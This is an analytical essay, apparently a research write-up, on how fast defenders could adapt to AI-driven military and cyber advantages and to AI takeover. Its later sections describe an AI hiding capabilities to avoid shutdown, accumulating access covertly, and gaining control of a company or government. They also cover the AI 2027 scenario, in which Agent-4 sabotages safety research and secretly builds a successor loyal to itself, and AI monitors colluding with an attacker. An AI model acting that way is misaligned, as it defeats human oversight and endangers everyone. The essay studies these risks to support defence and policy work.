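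A lead doesn't always shrink. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions. Imitation closed the gap in some runs, but in others even a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance. This could happen without AI improving itself, because wider use produced more data and higher profits paid for more infrastructure. The follower did much better if it acted while the gap was still small. Rivals would be able to see this kind of economic lead growing, so the leader would have to outpace them even though they knew what was happening.

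### Nuclear weapons as a limit

Even a large lead in AI may not let one country dominate another that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rodriguez describes three ways that Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Winter-Levy think an attacker could remove that threat. It could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives.

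To destroy every weapon at once, an attacker must be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, and each attempt is independent. It can expect three to survive, and its chance of destroying them all is only about 5%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need to be about 99.965% reliable against each weapon. In a real attack, the attempts wouldn't all be independent. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and the attacker would destroy all of them or none, depending on whether it found the submarine.

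Most academic experts think a country can deter a nuclear attack if a few of its own weapons would survive it. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage such surviving weapons could do, since losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20.

Cutting off launch orders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if the country is destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Weisiger adds that an AI has no reliable way into computers that aren't connected to outside networks. Stuxnet did reach such computers in Iran, probably on a USB stick, but an attack on nuclear forces would have to succeed everywhere at once.

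#### Weapons nobody has tested

An attacker can't rehearse against the real target. It can test its malware on a model of the enemy's network, but the model can only be as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about a very secret system. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon.

Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that new weapons have often performed unpredictably in war, and that a conflict between two sides with advanced AI might involve weapons and countermeasures nobody has seen before. Each side may also be wrong about what the other knows. For example, a Chinese hacking operation called Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before investigators discovered it in 2023.

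Drexler accepts that one side might eventually become strong enough to be certain of winning. But that could be especially dangerous, because the losing side might attack while it still could. For example, it might set off nuclear weapons high above the leader's coast to destroy the electronics in the leader's data centres.

#### Cheaper weapons and cheap countermeasures

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could undermine deterrence by the mid-2030s. Automating engineering work could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in space. If another country responded by building more missiles, each one might cost more to build than to stop.

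Pimpale's example of this needs more than a tenfold saving. An interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile, which would help the leader but not give it a clear advantage.

Winter-Levy also points out that rivals could see the leader building huge missile defences or filling an ocean with sensors, and would have time to respond. He worries more about AI that gets better at analysing intelligence a country already collects, because rivals might not notice the change.

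Many countermeasures are cheap, such as hiding mobile launchers under netting, driving them faster or building decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection, and so help deterrence survive. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect frightened governments to go further by letting more people order a launch or automating retaliation. These last two measures would make deterrence harder to defeat but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

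*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, a rival's temporary lead would do less damage before the country adapted, and governments would have less reason to race or strike first.

Deterrence protects a country's survival much better than its influence abroad. Goldstein and Salib think a country that lost the AI race could still prevent an invasion, but might be unable to stop the winner's wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Even victories in those wars might not last. The United States had far better technology in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but after many years of fighting it failed to impose the governments it wanted.

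### An AI acting for itself

Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities and people to lose, and their enemies know where these are. An AI acting for itself might have nothing comparable. If copies of it were running in data centres in the countries it was attacking, those countries would have to bomb their own territory to retaliate. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* makes the related point that threatening citizens doesn't deter terrorists and some dictators, because they don't care about those citizens.

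An AI would still depend on electricity and computer chips, and a threat to destroy those might deter it. The high-altitude explosions that Drexler describes would damage an AI more directly than they would harm people, although many people would die in the long power cuts that followed. But governments would have to realise a takeover was under way before they could make such a threat.

Pimpale separates capabilities that a country can announce, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret. A government with an overwhelming weapon can reveal it and demand surrender. If an AI revealed one before it was safe from shutdown, people would try to shut the AI down, so it would have more reason to use the weapon without warning. Pimpale expects secret capabilities to cause more harm for this reason.

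An AI might also gain control of a nuclear-armed government without fighting it. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines AIs taking over the company that built or bought them, and the company then taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some "skullduggery". Other countries then couldn't attack the AI without risking nuclear retaliation. But they would also keep their own weapons, so the AI would have locked in control of only one country.

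An AI might not show the restraint that Americans showed between 1945 and 1949. Bostrom argues that an AI might risk everything for a chance to expand, which governments rarely do. One of KatjaGrace's readers suggested that the United States would have refused a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but that an AI that wanted the resources of the whole universe might accept it.

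Human conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 people out of 100 seize power, 35 of them might then turn on the other 25. Bostrom points out that a single AI with one set of goals wouldn't have this problem, though a group of AIs with different goals could. Developers may also manage to make AIs cautious or unwilling to kill, in which case the AIs' own values would restrain them as fear of retaliation restrains governments.

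A government seeking dominance could stop once its main rivals had surrendered. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would have to make sure nobody could shut it down, even in countries it had never fought. Its lock-in time would therefore be longer, unless it could persuade most people to leave it running.

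## What changes when AI speeds up both attack and defence

AI will probably help defenders adapt faster, which would leave attackers less time to make their gains permanent. AI can already do much of the work of detecting attacks, analysing them and repairing software. It does less to speed up factories, field trials, purchasing and political decisions. Attackers can use AI too, and if they find new advantages more often, they could stay ahead even though each advantage lasts less time.

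### Which stages AI can shorten

The army facing the hypothetical jam-proof drone needed 214 days to adapt, and spent 130 of them getting lasers to its units. If AI made every other step ten times as fast, those steps would take about 8 days instead of 84. The adaptation lag would still be 138 days, about two-thirds of the original.

Defenders have more to gain in software, because a fix can be copied with almost no effort. An AI system that found the EternalBlue flaw in 2013 could have ended the National Security Agency's secret knowledge of it about four years earlier. But organisations would still have had to install the fix, which typically takes them about three months.

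AI is also better at some kinds of thinking than others. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The models did best on tasks where a computer could check the answer. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

AI should be good at devising software fixes, since a computer can check whether the old attack still works. It may help less with noticing a new kind of attack, because nobody yet knows what to look for. Better analysis also doesn't help if the people in charge reject it, as American officers did when they blamed submarine crews for failures caused by faulty torpedoes.

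Faster repair can even help attackers, because a published fix shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies told organisations in June to prepare for this kind of acceleration.

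AI could also make some attacks harder to notice. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes traps that look attractive until many moves later. If one side can plan twelve moves ahead and the other only eight, the first can set a trap that does damage on the tenth move.

### Equipment that takes decades to replace

The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. It formally began building the first in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and wants the class to serve until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve had gone on its first deployment, scientists would have made a century's worth of progress. They would have reached a level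 otherwise expected in 2130, about fifty years after the submarines' planned retirement.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes the general problem as two clocks, one for science and one for weapons programmes. Defence planners have assumed that the two would advance roughly in step, but AI could speed up science while weapons programmes stayed slow. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

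Science has already made some jumps of this kind. Between 1994 and 2016, computer predictions of the most complex protein structures rose in accuracy from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, they would have become nearly as accurate as experiments in the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold reached that level in 2020.

However, protein prediction suits AI unusually well because researchers had many known structures to train on and could check the answers. Finding a quiet submarine may be much harder to speed up. The tenfold figure is a supposition, and Pruet and colleagues say there is no sound way yet to project AI's effect on science. Pruet is an author of both papers, so they aren't independent support for each other. A country hunting submarines would also have to build its sensors and spread them through the ocean, which would take time and might give its rivals some warning.

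Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that one breakthrough couldn't defeat them all. The defender would then do some of the slow work of fielding before the surprise. They acknowledge that these preparations could also start an arms race.

Armed forces may be slow to use AI for defence even when it is available. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military's ability to absorb AI matters more than the technology. He compared the problem to being offered a feast when "your jaw is wired shut".

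### Many short advantages in a row

AI could let attackers do what drone makers do in Ukraine and replace each advantage as it fades, particularly where ideas are cheap to test. Generous and colleagues estimate that a small team of mathematicians might cost about a million dollars for each promising new idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, so the search could be worthwhile even if almost every idea failed.

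A simple calculation shows how short advantages add up. Suppose new advantages arrive at random at an average rate of r per week, and each lasts L weeks on average. The attacker then has rL live advantages on average, and the share of time in which it has at least one is

1 − e^(−rL).

With one new advantage every ten weeks, each lasting five weeks, rL is 0.5 and the share of time with at least one advantage is 39%. The table uses invented numbers throughout. It also gives the average length of an unbroken stretch with at least one advantage, which is (e^(rL) − 1) ÷ r.

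| | New advantage every | Average life | Share of time with an advantage | Average unbroken stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 39% | 6.5 weeks |
| Attack ten times as fast | 1 week | 5 weeks | 99% | 2.8 years |
| Attack and defence both ten times as fast | 1 week | 3.5 days | 39% | 4.5 days |
| Attack ten times as fast, defence ten times as fast except in fielding | 1 week | 3.2 weeks | 96% | 24 weeks |

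If only the attacker speeds up, it almost always has an advantage. If defenders speed up by the same factor, the attacker again has an advantage 39% of the time, but each period of advantage is much shorter than before. That helps defenders a great deal if the attacker needs several uninterrupted weeks to lock in its gains. If AI also makes locking in gains ten times as fast, everything happens sooner, but the attacker's odds of success are the same as before the speedup.

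The last row applies the proportions from the drone example. Defenders who speed up everything except fielding tenfold still face an advantage 96% of the time. They would need to speed up fielding as well, or prepare countermeasures that work against many different surprises.

The formula's assumption that defenders can work on any number of surprises at once is too optimistic. Suppose a single team handles surprises one at a time and needs five weeks for each. The attacker has an advantage half the time if a surprise arrives every ten weeks, but if one arrives every week, the backlog keeps growing, much as it has for the volunteers receiving Project Glasswing's reports.

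Surprises can also arrive in clusters. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws in October 2026 that people called "Black October". The wave strained the specialists who respond to cyber attacks, though Lambert thinks their heavy workload was a sign that the system was working.

In other ways, the formula is too pessimistic. It treats all live advantages as equally useful, although a flaw in one company's software doesn't help an attacker take over a power grid that doesn't use it. It also assumes the supply of advantages never runs out, but defenders can search for flaws with the same AI tools and sometimes remove a whole class of them at once.

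An attacker could save up advantages and use them one after another, leaving no gaps between them. Ten advantages lasting five weeks each would cover nearly a year. But AI may make secrets harder to keep. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a way to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years before others published the idea. Pruet and colleagues point out that a sufficiently good AI could rediscover such technical secrets without spying. This would lower what Axelrod and Iliev call persistence, giving the attacker a reason to use an advantage sooner.

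### Preparing before attackers get the capability

Defenders can sometimes prepare for a new advantage before anyone uses it against them. If a leading AI model can do something dangerous, they can guess that cheaper models will soon be able to do it too. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time until the capability is widely available an "adaptation buffer."

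Toner's argument rests on how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Keeping a capability away from every criminal would therefore require ever stricter controls on ordinary computers. Toner thinks this would fail and restrict people's freedom, so governments should use the delay to prepare.

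Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, and better testing can lengthen it by showing earlier that the capability is coming. If a capability appears in a leading model in January and anyone can download it in July, the buffer is six months. If a forecast had made the danger clear the previous October, defenders would have nine months.

They could use the time to help power companies improve their security, for example, or to stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous.

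Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They describe adaptation as a three-step cycle and define resilience as society's capacity to adapt. Their framework includes three kinds of measure, which they illustrate with the example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff.

- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find.
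- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train staff to recognise the emails and let very few people see sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that the thief wouldn't know which ones to believe.

Remedies matter particularly for takeover because they can lengthen the lock-in time. If a country has spare power stations and has practised repairing its networks, an attacker gains less by shutting down the grid and has to do more to make the gain permanent.

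Toner's buffer offers much less protection against an AI system that attacks on its own initiative. It works when the best models belong to people who will warn everyone else. If the leading model is itself the attacker, it may have the capability before anyone has started to prepare. Toner says the argument doesn't cover AI takeover, and is less optimistic about adapting to machines that are more capable than people.

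### How far apart AI models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly indicates how long the buffer is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

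The lag has stayed fairly stable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier appears to be longer for hacking. In October, Lee and Barry estimated it at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December, AISI reported that the gap had broadly held. AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably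 to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Developers can affect the lag in hacking by holding back only their models' hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot deliberately made the model worse at writing working attacks before releasing its weights. This can't explain Lee and Barry's figure, which they based on a different model and published before Moonshot announced this one.

A lag of three months also covers more progress than it used to. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model three months behind can manage tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one six and a half months behind, less than a third as long. These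 comparisons are rough because METR mostly uses software tasks, while the lags come from other tests.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the task lengths were much less certain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a separate METR estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, a three-month lag now represents about as much progress as a six-month lag did then.

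#### Why this is not an adaptation lag

These lags measure how long it takes a second group to build a model with a similar test score, not how long it takes anyone to counter what the first model can do. A defender might have the same capability as the attacker and still need months to replace vulnerable equipment, as Germany did with chaff.

Defenders can also adapt to an attack faster than they can catch up with the attacker's AI. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's network through a flaw that has a simple fix, the hospital doesn't need a better AI to install the fix. The adaptation lag could be a day even if the model lag is six months.

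The open-weight lag mainly affects when criminals and other outsiders get a capability. Many defenders can already use the best closed models. If one of those models tried to take over, the important gap would be between that model and the best AI that people could still trust. Public release dates don't measure that gap, because companies may have stronger models they haven't released.

### Giving defenders a model first

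Developers can try to give selected defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before its public release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models when this works. Withholding a model slows down only those who can't get something similar another way. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the model, train its own on the model's answers or use a foreign competitor's model, but a volunteer who maintains a small program probably can't get a similar model.

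The defenders gain a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before an adversary obtains a substitute and before the public release. Commey assumes that the deployment and substitution times are random and independent. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ per year and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

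μ ÷ (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)].

In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average to get ready, adversaries take three months on average to get a substitute, and the public release comes after one year. The defenders have about an 11% chance of being ready first. Delaying the release forever would barely raise that chance, because the adversaries usually have a substitute long before the defenders are ready.

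Faster deployment can help defenders more than a later public release, as a less extreme example with invented numbers shows. Suppose defenders need four months on average to deploy, adversaries need six, and the public release comes after six months. Defenders then have a 55% chance of finishing before both the adversaries and the release. Delaying the release to twelve months raises that chance only to 60%, while halving the defenders' deployment time raises it to 74%.

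The formula describes a single deployment, but real defenders look after many different systems. It also leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the defenders who receive the model. Commey doesn't conclude that one release policy is always best. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44% and a defender-first period in 31%, but these shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose.

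### How a pause can shorten the time to respond

If two countries agreed to stop developing stronger AI while they worked on safety, each would worry that the other was secretly continuing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time each would have to respond if the other did.

If a country with a six-month lead stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as the gap closes.

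If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster. It would take 8.6 months if it started one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

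Countries can compensate with more intensive monitoring until the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay it to nearly 32 months.

In this example, only a 32% chance of catching the follower country in time is needed to deter it from cheating, because it gains a lot from cooperating. If it cheated anyway, it would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time. An AI that wanted to restart its own development secretly might value the outcomes very differently, so monitoring that deterred a government might not deter the AI.

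The numbers come from a hypothetical scenario and assumptions about what each country values. Gan also finds that the cheating follower may not stay ahead. Once it overtakes the leader, it can no longer learn from it, and the leader, after restarting, still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating is therefore decisive only if the follower can do something valuable with a temporary lead.

The time available to respond also affects whether either side attacks first. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country has less reason for a preventive attack if it believes it can respond to a rival's breakthrough in time. A pause that lets computing power build up could weaken that confidence, even if nobody cheats.

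### Could defenders trust their own AI?

Defenders who rely on AI to keep up with AI attacks may have to let it act before a person can review its actions. An AI system with permission to change the software on every computer in a country could close a flaw in hours. If it were trying to take over, it could use the same permission to give itself lasting access. The programme to speed up adaptation would then have shortened the attacker's lock-in time.

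Some evidence supports taking this seriously. Generous and colleagues cite research in which models deceived the people overseeing them and hid their real aims. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a July incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network.

Using several AI systems to watch each other helps only if they fail in different ways. Suppose each of five monitors has an 80% chance of reporting an attack. If their mistakes are independent, at least one reports it in more than 99.9% of cases. The chance stays at 80% if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, and falls to zero if all five share the attacker's goals and keep quiet.

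Defenders could use an older model that they trust more to check the work of a newer one. At the rate of progress METR currently measures, a model from three months earlier can manage tasks only about half as long, but checking work is often easier than doing it. A weaker model could test whether a software fix stops an attack, though it might miss a well-hidden flaw in the fix.

People can also limit a defensive AI by letting it propose repairs but not install them. This protects people from the AI but slows repairs, so the sensible limit depends on how dangerous the delay is. A company might let AI repair its website automatically but require two engineers to approve any change to a power station.

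Some countermeasures don't require trust in any AI. Bernardi and colleagues recommend redundancy in critical infrastructure and plans for rapid repair. Offline backups and manual controls work regardless of the AI systems' goals, but people have to put them in place before the attack.

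## How AI takeover scenarios compare with these timescales

History is a fairly good guide to how quickly people would respond to an open AI attack, but a poor one for a takeover that they don't recognise as an attack. Most takeover scenarios involve at least one of four things: a sudden attack on computer networks, a hidden build-up of access and resources, a new kind of weapon, or a slow gain of legitimate control.

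### Four scenarios

People would notice a sudden attack on computer networks within minutes or days, because systems would stop working. Defenders contained WannaCry within hours, and Saudi Aramco cleaned its workstations within two weeks. Fixing the underlying flaws would take longer, since organisations need between three weeks and three months to fix half of those that attackers are using. These cases are a poor guide to an AI attack, because an AI could change its methods as defenders responded and might disable the networks they use to coordinate.

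A surprise attack alone probably wouldn't give an AI lasting control. Data centres depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts, and an AI that crippled the power grid could soon shut itself down too. Until robots can do this work, the AI would need months or years to make its control last, unless it could coerce or persuade enough people to keep working for it.

In a hidden build-up, an AI gathers passwords, money and computing power. The closest comparison is with spies in computer networks. Those caught in 2025 had typically been inside for about four months, and Volt Typhoon went undetected for years. But an AI needs more than a spy does, because every extra copy uses chips and electricity that somebody pays for. Developers can also examine an AI's internal workings and test thousands of copies, which nobody can do with a human spy. On the other hand, a company might have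 given the AI the job of looking for intruders.

Defenders would notice a new weapon within hours if it did its damage at once, or within weeks if the harm was delayed. In the World Wars, they usually found a partial answer within days and fielded a good one within eight months. More recently, fibre-optic drones have kept their advantage for much longer. All these weapons killed only a small share of the defenders in the first weeks, so plenty of people were left to adapt. An AI might wait to attack until it had a weapon that would leave too few people to do so.

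*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises, with 119 participants, about a related crisis in which a pandemic begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. A deliberate attacker would be harder to deal with, because it could respond to what the defenders did.

If an AI slowly gained control by legitimate means, people would see it happening from the start, and many would welcome it. Companies would let the AI manage more of their work, politicians would take its advice, and armies would let it run their equipment. None of the usual timescales fits, because nobody would think an attack had begun. The closest cases are those in which people knew the countermeasure but didn't use it, such as the four months the American navy took to organise coastal convoys. But the navy could see that it had a problem because ships kept sinking, whereas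 this AI would be making people richer.

The ranges below are rough judgements, and the lock-in times are much less certain than the historical figures.

| Scenario | When people would notice | Time needed for lock-in | Closest historical timescale | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | Minutes to days after it starts | Months to years, or weeks if robots can replace workers | Hours to two weeks to contain and clean up, three weeks to three months to fix half the flaws | Medium |
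| Hidden build-up | Months to years after it starts, or never | Years in secret, then days to months in the open | About four months for spies who were caught, years for some others | Low |
| New weapon | Hours to weeks after first use | Weeks to years, depending on the damage and on robots | Days to four months for a first answer, weeks to eight months to field a good one | Low |
| Legitimate control | At once, but they may not see the danger for years | One to ten years | No close match | Very low |

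### The story in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, combines a hidden build-up, a slow gain of legitimate control and a new weapon. In one of its two endings, the United States keeps racing China and people lose control. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *AI 2027* that the forecasters' median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035, so the story shows roughly the single most likely timing rather than the middle of their estimates.

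The main characters are a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its AI systems Agent-4 and Agent-5.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve Agent-4 |
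| December 2027 | People have their last plausible chance to keep control |
| End of 2028 | Factories under AI direction make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree to merge into a successor, Consensus-1 |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons |

People have about three months between the first good evidence and their last good chance to act on it. The open attack comes two and a half years later, when it is far too late to adapt.

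The researchers soon notice the problem. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal workings also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the cause.

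The committee's doubts have some basis. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is plotting, and that a probe flags 90% of plotters but also 20% of harmless models. A flag then raises the chance to only 33%. If a second, independent and equally accurate test also flags the model, the chance rises to 69%. But the committee is wrong to ask for proof, because a one-in-three chance that the company's main AI is plotting against it would be reason enough to stop.

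Agent-5 then gains power through office politics, lobbying and good advice. It could try to seize control openly in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. According to AI 2027, the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

### Would defences improve too?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that the story gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve (*My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik, 2025). He points out that cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 in the same story. If one AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he thinks the second-best AI should be able to install air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

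Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, telling people at once when they are infected by a factor of three, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring that to one or fewer. But Buterin puts the combined cut at 10- to 20-fold, and a tenfold cut would still let measles spread slowly. These are illustrative guesses, but they show how several imperfect defences can combine into a strong one.

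He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Once developers have AI that finds flaws as well as an attacker's AI does, they can remove the flaws before releasing a program. People could also have an AI loyal to them that warns them when another AI is manipulating them. A high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose, so defenders wouldn't have to win outright.

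Buterin names three conditions for this to work. Consensus-1 must not control all the local forces responsible for physical security. It must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

Kokotajlo thinks the story breaks these conditions long before the attack. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) explains that nobody in the story ever learns to make AI loyal to anyone, so no loyal second-best AI exists to install the filters. He also imagines the leading companies buying or squashing their rivals in 2028. A commenter on the post, abramdemski, added that people would be relying on the hostile AIs to invent the defences, and the AIs could do it badly.

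Kokotajlo also argues that surviving a first strike is very different from winning the war. Even if France's power grid and networks withstood the hacking, the country would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. The story's numbers support him. If factories made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and output doubled every year, they would have made about 30 million more by mid-2030. That is more than the number of active-duty soldiers in the world, although most of the robots would be doing other work.

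Kokotajlo and the researcher Tom Davidson disagree about how large a lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind the hostile ones would lose. He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the front. Davidson replied that six months should be acceptable, because building the physical equipment for a takeover would take years.

Who is right depends largely on how fast the robot economy grows. If two such economies double every year and one starts six months late, the later one will be 71% as large as the other. If they double every three months, it will be 25% as large, and if they double every month, less than 2%. AI 2027 assumes a doubling time of a year or somewhat less, which favours Davidson's view, provided a trustworthy rival exists. Better weapons could still give the leader a larger advantage than economic size alone would.

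Yudkowsky, another participant, doubted that defences would arrive in time even if they were possible. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before these became a problem. The record of earlier surprises is mixed. The Allies prepared for the acoustic torpedo before they met it, but WannaCry could still stop a chipmaker's production 17 months after Microsoft released the fix.

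Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defenders will do better with more time. When Buterin wrote, the length of tasks AI could do on its own was doubling about every seven months. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so defenders may have less time than he hoped.

### What governments would do

According to The Strategist, China was the first country to prepare for AI incidents at the national level. China's February 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines describe a four-phase response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI in September 2025.

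California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but no US federal plan covers what to do once an AI system becomes dangerously capable, according to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

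The most detailed evidence about how officials might behave comes from an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems around the world. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading.

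Their preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan if China had attacked, but to work with China immediately to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. A government could hardly do both, so one that wrongly blamed China might waste the first week preparing to fight a country whose help it needed.

Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres an attacker might have taken over. They doubted the government could shut down particular robots, vehicles and control systems, and they didn't know which ones were most at risk. Some suggested physical off switches, which would still work if an attacker controlled the software.

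The exercise shows that noticing an attack at once doesn't guarantee a quick response. It can't show how long it would take to identify a rogue AI, because RAND chose the one-week delay in advance. Only about a third of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and each session lasted two hours.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends direct lines between governments, like the "red phones" of the Cold War, and better information sharing with AI companies, which hold most of the data about AI failures. Both would help governments find out sooner what was happening. Gruetzemacher proposes making infrastructure and institutions resilient enough to limit the harm while people regain control.

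### The case that people would catch up in time

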